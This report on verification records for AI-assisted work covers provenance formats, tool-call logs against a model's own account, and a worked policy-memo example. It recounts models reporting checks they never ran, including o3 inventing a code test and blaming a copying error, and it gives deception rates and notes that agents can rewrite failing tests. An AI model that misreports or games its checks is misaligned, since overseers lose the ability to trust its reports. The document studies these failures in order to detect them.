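Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, proposed a format in *Agent Trace* (2026) for recording which lines of code an AI wrote. A record can link lines 42 to 67 of a file, for example, to a particular version of the project, a model and the conversation that produced them. It can also include a hash of those lines, so that software can recognise them if they move. The hash in Cursor's example can track code within a project, but it wouldn't stop someone from forging a match, because it is not cryptographic and has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

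Agent Trace has no standard field for recording checks, and its list of non-goals includes judging the quality of the AI's code. That is reasonable for a provenance format, but readers could misunderstand some of its fields. A contributor can be "mixed", which covers both AI code edited by a human and human code edited by an AI, and neither implies a review. The example includes "confidence: 0.95" without explaining it, and a hurried reader might conclude that the code is 95% likely to be correct.

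The format's rules require a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but the sample records mistakenly use 0.1.0, so software that followed the rules strictly would reject them. Automatic checks easily find this kind of error, but they would pass a well-formed record of a test that never happened.

Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format for recording both the code an AI produced and the session in which it did so. The session record can include messages, reasoning and tool use, which makes it more useful for verification because a reader could look for the test run itself.

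| Format | How it identifies the version | What it records about checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROV | Each version can be a separate entity | Who did what with which files, but no standard verdict |
| SLSA verification summary | Hash of the file | A pass or fail against a named policy |
| C2PA Content Credentials | Signed hash of the file | No required check of the content |
| Linux tags | The patch that the tag appears on | That a named person tested or reviewed it |
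| Agent Trace | Project version, with an optional hash | No standard field |

### System logs and the AI's own account

A list of tests can come from the software that ran them or from the AI model that asked for them. The two lists may look the same, but the software's list is much stronger evidence because the software records each test when it runs. The model writes its list as it writes any other text, and may leave out a test or include one that never ran.

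*Stay traceable*, guidance for researchers from the publisher Frontiers, relies heavily on the model's account of its own work. It provides prompts that researchers can paste into a chat to have the assistant produce, at the end of a session, a dated log, a draft disclosure based strictly on that log, and a verification checklist. A longer prompt asks for the tasks, the data the researcher provided, every source the assistant used, the claims that need verification, and instructions for checking the riskiest ones.

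Some of these requests are sensible. In seconds, an assistant can draft a list of claims to check, which may include some the researcher would have missed. The prompt asks for claims that still "require verification", so the list starts as checks still to be done. The researcher should still add to it, because an assistant that had silently dropped the hospital's blank rows might not list them as a risk.

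Asking the assistant for a list of sources is less reliable. If it names a report it never opened, the disclosure will repeat the mistake, because the model writes the disclosure from its own log. Long sessions add to the risk and make the model a poor choice to write the only record. Frontiers warns that models progressively forget earlier instructions and advises researchers to repeat the main ones every 15 messages.

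A better arrangement would take the dates, model version, files, sources and test runs from the software's log, and use the model to summarise them and suggest what to check. The researcher would then enter the checks they did and the results. The record should show whether the software, the model or the researcher supplied each entry.

### When agents report checks they did not do

Models sometimes report checks they did not run. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, describes a case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). When a user asked OpenAI's o3 for a large prime number, the model gave a number and described testing it with a Python program, although it could not run one. After the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake.

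For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave models coding tasks made impossible by an obstacle, such as missing network access, and measured how often they were deceptive instead of admitting that they could not finish. The rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive.

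These figures also cover other kinds of deception, so the rate for invented checks alone would be lower. Both models are also several generations old, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But even a low rate matters in a long record. If an agent reports 200 checks and 2% of them never happened, four entries are false, and a reader cannot tell which.

Software can find many false or outdated entries by comparing the agent's account with the log of its tool calls. If the agent reports that all tests passed but the log contains no test run after the last edit, the entry is either false or out of date. The comparison takes little enough computation to run on every entry, while human spot audits rarely cover them all. It also catches checks that the agent reported but never ran, even when the claim itself is true. An auditor who only repeats the calculation would miss these.

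Comparing an agent's claims with the software's log works only if the agent cannot edit the log. The software should also save hashes of the test files, because an agent can make a failing test pass by rewriting it. The comparison can confirm only that an action took place. An agent may open a real source and misreport what it found, or run the right tests on the wrong file, so someone still has to compare the artefact with the claim.

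### Privacy, lawsuits and unread logs

Detailed logs can expose private information. The consultant's prompts may contain patients' names, and a list of opened files could reveal another client's project. SLSA partly solves this by letting a trusted verifier examine the evidence and publish only the result. The hospital could similarly let its data officer inspect the booking records and give outside readers a signed summary, though those readers would have to trust the officer.

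Replacing private data with a hash does not always hide it. If the log contains the hash of a six-digit patient number, anyone can calculate the hashes of all one million possible numbers and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long, secret random string to the number before calculating the hash prevents this.

Logs can also become evidence in a lawsuit. In the United States, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. If the hospital sued over the wrong rate, a log might show that nobody had opened the booking system before delivery. If a consultant had done the recount, the log could help prove it. The Delaware lawyer who had to reconstruct how his firm used AI and checked its citations could have used a log to answer much of the judge's order.

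Companies that fear lawsuits may log less or tell staff to discuss doubts by phone. They would do better to decide in advance what to keep and for how long, as auditors do with their working papers. Deleting logs on a routine schedule is usually defensible, but deleting them once a lawsuit is likely can lead to penalties.

Copyright could also lead to disputes. LPAR quotes US guidance that people who register a work should claim only the parts written by humans. A line-by-line record such as Agent Trace could help a company make that claim accurately, or help a competitor challenge it.

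Managers could also use the same data for surveillance of their staff. They could use Agent Trace to rank programmers by the share of code they wrote themselves, or use timestamps to find the slowest reviewer. Time spent checking is a poor measure of quality, and people who know they are being timed can leave a document open while they do something else. Giving only auditors and investigators access to the detailed log would reduce the temptation to use it for performance reviews.

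Most logs are also too long to read. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls while preparing the hospital report, reading the list at five seconds per call would take almost three hours, longer than the recount that would have found the error. The manager needs a short record whose entries each link to the relevant part of the log, and can follow the links for the few claims that matter most.

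## A verification record built from the evidence

A verification record can be short enough to read and still cover the ten fields in this table. "Judgement" means that no study has measured whether the field helps. Nobody has tested the ten fields together.

| Field | What to enter | Main reason | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The version checked, and any changes since | Danish surgical teams often counted sponges too early, and an AI can rewrite a paragraph after someone has checked it | Analogy |
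| Claims | The most important claims one by one, the rest in groups | A passing check can apply to something other than the author's claim | Measured mismatches in mathematics |
| Type of check | What the checker ran or read | Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped numbers but 31% of errors about definitions | Experiment |
| Coverage | How many claims, out of how many, and how the checker chose them | The number of remaining errors depends on it | Arithmetic |
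| Checker | Name, experience and any part in the draft | Pairs of nurses checking independently caught more planted errors than nurses alone | Experiment for independence, judgement for the name |
| What the checker saw first | The draft's answer, the AI's explanation or neither | Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists much less accurate | Experiment |
| Errors found and corrected | Each error and its correction | Readers can estimate how many errors remain | Arithmetic |
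| Not checked | Claims and questions that nobody examined | Many authors admitted missing steps once Nature's journals asked about them | Analogy |
| Evidence | The file, page or query behind each check | An outsider can repeat the check | Judgement |
| Acceptance | Who accepts the work, and what they read first | Someone has to answer for the result | Judgement |

By professional custom, auditors and courts already ask for evidence and a responsible person, but nobody has compared similar work done with and without these two things.

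### What the entries should contain

The version field can have legal consequences. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines that cover the EU's exemption for AI text reviewed by a human. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the review must include fact-checking, and superficial or automated checks do not count. Any substantive change by an AI after sign-off ends the exemption, so publishers need to know which version the editor approved.

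The entry for a number should identify the calculation or source it came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether a number appeared in the files would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

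Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right result. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it passed. But it passed only about a quarter of all the claims, and the annotators could also trace most of the rest. A record therefore needs separate entries for "could not trace" and "wrong".

The evidence field should also state whether the checker repeated the work or only reviewed saved results. A supplement to *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) makes this distinction and links claims to exact files. If the checker only reviewed saved results, the check did not confirm that the code still produces them.

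Reading an answer before checking it can affect even a diligent search. In one of two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read an AI model's answers and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. "Looked it up online" is therefore weaker evidence when the checker had already read the draft.

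For an AI checker, this field should list the text the checker received. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an AI assistant claimed that an archive held exactly 20 documents dated 1920, but the true number was 4,772. Three AI verifiers rejected the claim when the search output included a note that it listed only the first 20. Without that note, the output would have given them no reason to object.

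When an AI model checks a draft, the record also needs an entry for the model's part in producing that draft. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) reports using an AI system throughout the research, including to challenge the argument, and states that the system's criticism "was not independent validation".

Corrections are most useful when the checker logs each one. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), researchers checked 68 records, containing 884 values in total, that an AI had drafted from published papers. They changed 31 of the records but did not log which values they changed. The error rate could have been anywhere from 3.5%, if each of those 31 records had one wrong value, to about 46%, if every value in them was wrong.

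*Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026), a study of materials that turn heat into electricity, has a good example of a "not checked" list. The list includes whether values in one dataset match the source papers and whether the study's design guidelines are valid, so anyone planning to use the guidelines can see that they still need testing. A separate inventory lists who performed each check and whether anyone confirmed it independently.

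The list should also mention omissions, because checkers tend to focus on what is written. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI products. A verification panel confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of suspected omissions. Many of the suspected omissions may not have been real, but omissions are also harder to confirm because someone has to decide what the note should have contained.

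The acceptance field addresses what *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) calls unowned judgment, in which an AI has shaped a decision and no person or institution will take responsibility for it. The person named may not have read the work, so the entry should also list what they read.

### A policy memo with 200 claims

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to make buses free for people under 18. Lena, a policy analyst, has an AI model draft a memo with 200 factual claims and 40 cited sources. Eight of the claims are key figures, such as the yearly cost, that could decide the vote. Another 72 are less important statistics, 90 describe what a source found or recommended, and 30 are background statements with no source. Her colleague Omar, who did not work on the draft, helps check it.

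The record starts with three entries about the whole memo:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Lena and Omar checked version 5. The council received version 6, which differs only by the corrections below. |
| Not checked | 48 of the less important statistics; the sources for 76 statements that the AI checker did not flag; all 30 background statements; whether the memo leaves out important studies |
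| Acceptance | Ruth, head of transport policy, read the memo and the record but did not repeat any checks. |

The rest covers each group of claims, plus the list of sources:

| Claims | Type of check and coverage | Checker, and what they saw first | Errors found and corrected | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 key figures | Recalculated all 8 from ticket and budget records | Omar, who had the definitions but not the memo's figures | 1: the cost left out school buses, and rose from $2.1 million to $2.9 million | Saved queries with dated output |
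| 72 other statistics | Compared 24, chosen at random, with the cited pages | Omar, who had read the memo's sentences | 2: both numbers came from the wrong year | List of the 24, with page numbers |
| 90 statements about sources | A second AI model compared all 90 with the sources, and Lena read the 14 passages it flagged | The model and Lena, who both had the memo's sentences | 5: all overstated the source | The model's output and Lena's notes |
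| 30 background statements | None | Nobody | Unknown | None |
| 40 cited sources | Software looked up all 40 in library catalogues | Software, which had only the reference list | 1: the report did not exist, and Lena replaced it with a real one that she had read | Search log |

The usual alternative, a sentence such as "all content was reviewed by the authors", would be true even if Lena had only skimmed the memo.

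A council member can see from the record that the eight key figures had the strongest check. Omar calculated them from the original records before seeing the memo's answers, and found an $800,000 error. Anyone with access to the data can rerun his saved queries.

The less important statistics are less reliable. Omar found 2 errors in a random sample of 24, which suggests about 4 more among the 48 he did not check. The sample is small, so the 95% range is 0 to 15, and that assumes Omar noticed every error in the sample. If one of the 48 matters to the vote, the council member can ask for a check before relying on it.

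The AI comparison covered all 90 statements about sources. Lena confirmed 5 of the 14 problems it flagged, so it can find real errors, but nobody knows what share of them it catches. Reading some of the 76 unflagged passages would be a reasonable next step. The council member now knows that the record gives no reason to trust the 30 background statements.

### Rules for using the record

Lena should open the record when she starts the memo, while there is still time for a recount. The University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research* offers a log with a row for each use of AI and columns that include human review and changes made. The university estimates that filling in a row during the project takes less than a minute. That seems realistic for a language edit, but describing a recount would take longer.

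Software should fill in what it can from its logs, and Lena and Omar should enter what they found. The form should include the question "What cost did you get from the budget records?" instead of "Did you check the cost?"

"Not checked" has to be an acceptable answer, with penalties only for false entries. Ye similarly argues that people should be able to disclose AI involvement without an automatic penalty. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) offers a little encouraging evidence. Six AI reviewers rated versions of 150 real conference submissions that differed only in their statements on AI use. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly lower any reviewer's ratings, though there was some evidence of lower ratings for work attributed to AI agents or AI authors. The study did not test admissions of unchecked claims, and human readers may be less forgiving.

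The length of the record should depend on how much harm an error could do. Two lines are enough for an internal email, while a report that will determine hospital staffing may need a row for every important figure. Lena can also make checking faster by having the AI cite a passage for each claim.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI models on six document tasks from financial services, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. When the AI gave no confidence levels, reviewers had to check all the output. When it cited passages and stated its confidence, they could check the least confident answers first and skip about half the output. The error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the AI also check its own work reduced the share reviewers had to check to 44%, but took about twice as long and met the limit in 16 of 20 setups.

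The AI's confidence may be less useful for checking a policy memo. When the models summarised real fund documents, their confidence hardly distinguished correct statements from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Lena should therefore choose which claims to check mainly by importance, and also check some at random, even if the AI was sure of them.

Finally, after Lena hands over the record, someone outside the team should re-check a random sample of entries. Eigner and colleagues recommend repeating part of an AI audit with a different model or a human, because an auditor with the same training as the AI that did the work may miss the same errors. Each time, Ruth could re-check one of the eight key figures and a few other entries.

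### Objections to keeping a record

The most common complaint will be that the record takes too long. If Omar spends 45 minutes writing it, he could have used that time to check nine more statistics at five minutes each. That would often be a better use of his time for low-stakes work, but the record seems worth 45 minutes for the bus memo because the council can use it to see which claims still need checking.

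A shorter form will not guarantee that people complete it. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a UK business school where 74% of students did not complete a compulsory AI declaration on their coursework cover sheet. Managers have to make time for the record and read it. Dang and Nguyen recommend counting verification in staff workloads, since it otherwise becomes unpaid work for junior staff.

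People may also game the record once managers use it to judge them. Lena and Omar personally checked 46 of the 200 claims, or 23%. If Lena listed another 100 trivial claims, such as the name of the council, and marked them all as checked, coverage would rise to 146 of 300, or 49%, but the memo would be no more reliable. Managers should therefore avoid targets for total coverage and look at the key claims separately. They should also avoid targets for errors found, because a low count can mean a good draft or a poor check.

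Lawyers may worry that an admitted gap in checking will be used against the organisation. If a consultant writes "did not check the source records" and the figure turns out to be wrong, the client's lawyers can use that admission. But leaving it out offers limited protection, because software logs and testimony can reveal the same gap. A client who read the warning before acting will also find it harder to claim to have been misled. The worry is more serious when the unchecked figure decides the outcome, since delivering it anyway may look careless. The consultant should then check the figure, remove it or get the client's agreement before delivering it. Nobody has measured whether honest records increase or reduce liability overall.

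A neat record can also falsely reassure readers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that institutions with too much to review keep approving work at the same pace. Reviewers barely examine some of it or don't examine it at all, and they judge some by signals such as the applicant's reputation, but the institution seems to work normally from the outside. A verification record could become part of that routine. Putting the unchecked items near the top and testing reviewers with planted errors both make this less likely. Ruth should also keep the word "verified" off the memo's cover.

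### Should only errors in the result count?

A more fundamental objection is that Lena is responsible for the memo, so only its errors should matter. The council wants correct figures and doesn't need a record of how she got them. If she is held accountable for every mistake, she has a reason to find the best way to check each claim, including ways that aren't on any form. A required procedure is easier to game, and it lets her defend a wrong figure by pointing out that she completed every field.

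Research on forecasting gives this view some support. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month tournament on world events. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning process or both. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), the accuracy group's combined forecasts averaged 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the process group and 0.30 for the group judged on both.

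*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no clear overall difference between judging people on results and judging them on process. People did better on the six complex tasks when judged on results and better on the three simple tasks when judged on process. The findings varied widely within both groups of tasks, so this pattern is tentative. If it holds, a required procedure would suit looking up references better than judging whether the memo's argument is sound.

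arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, already enforces a rule about results. FlowingData (2026) quotes its computer science chair, Thomas Dietterich, as saying that authors take full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Authors who post unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban, and careful authors have no extra form to complete.

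Many errors never come to light. The forecasting tournament's organisers could score everyone because every question eventually had an answer, but nobody will score the memo's 200 claims unless somebody checks them. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. A real number from the wrong year would not meet that standard. Research integrity experts cited in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) say even this narrow rule may be impossible to police at scale.

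The council also has to vote before it can see the results. If free travel costs $800,000 more than the memo predicted, punishing Lena a year later will not recover the money. A record lets the council judge the risk while it can still ask for another check.

The objection is right about work whose errors show up quickly and easily, such as a script that visibly fails on its first run, and a record adds little there. For other work, Lena should remain responsible for errors whether or not she completed the form. The tournament suggests that the two approaches can be combined with little loss of accuracy, and people judged on both were more effective at sharing knowledge than those judged on accuracy alone.

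### How an organisation could test the record

An organisation that produces many memos could test whether the record reduces errors by randomly assigning each AI-drafted memo to one of three groups. Analysts would add the usual sentence about review to memos in the first group and complete a verification record for those in the second. They would also complete a record for memos in the third group, knowing that someone would re-check a random sample. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the record from the effect of the re-checking.

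Before the analysts start checking, someone outside their team would plant ten errors in each draft and keep a list of them. The errors should resemble the mistakes AI drafts contain, such as numbers from the wrong year, overstated findings and missing studies. After Ruth or another manager accepts a memo, the outsider would count the planted errors that remain and remove them before anyone uses the memo. Staff should know the test is under way, although this may make all three groups more careful than usual.

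The outsider also has to get the answers right. In Ahuja's study, one answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and the error was discovered only because the result looked implausible. A second person should therefore confirm that each planted error is wrong and that the original text was right.

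Suppose 40% of planted errors survive with the usual sentence, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. If the errors were independent, each group would need about 350 of them, or 35 memos at ten per memo. But errors in the same memo have the same checker, so they tend to survive or be caught together. With a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many memos, or about 67.

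A smaller organisation could give the same draft to two analysts and ask only one of them to keep a record. This doubles the work per memo but removes differences in difficulty between drafts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a large experiment of this kind that randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at a machine learning conference to a strict or a permissive policy on AI use. The researchers could then compare reviews written under the two policies for each of 940 papers.

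Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the outsider should also check 20 random claims in each finished memo without knowing its group. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) measured the errors left after three levels of checking. Six AI agents made serious errors in 19.4% of runs when only access permissions limited them, 16.7% when fixed rules were added, and 13.2% when an AI checker was added as well. The researchers also looked for serious errors in free text that their scoring did not cover.

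False corrections need counting too, since a checker can replace a right number with a wrong one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many an AI checker found, and separately reviewed 316 problems the checker had reported in published papers to see how many were real.

A separate test should measure whether the record helps readers. Managers could receive the same memo with either the usual sentence or a record, and choose five claims to re-check before making a decision. The memo would contain several errors among the claims that the record lists as unchecked. If the record helps, managers who have it should choose those claims more often. If they don't, and the record also fails to reduce the number of surviving errors, the organisation should drop it and spend the time on checking.
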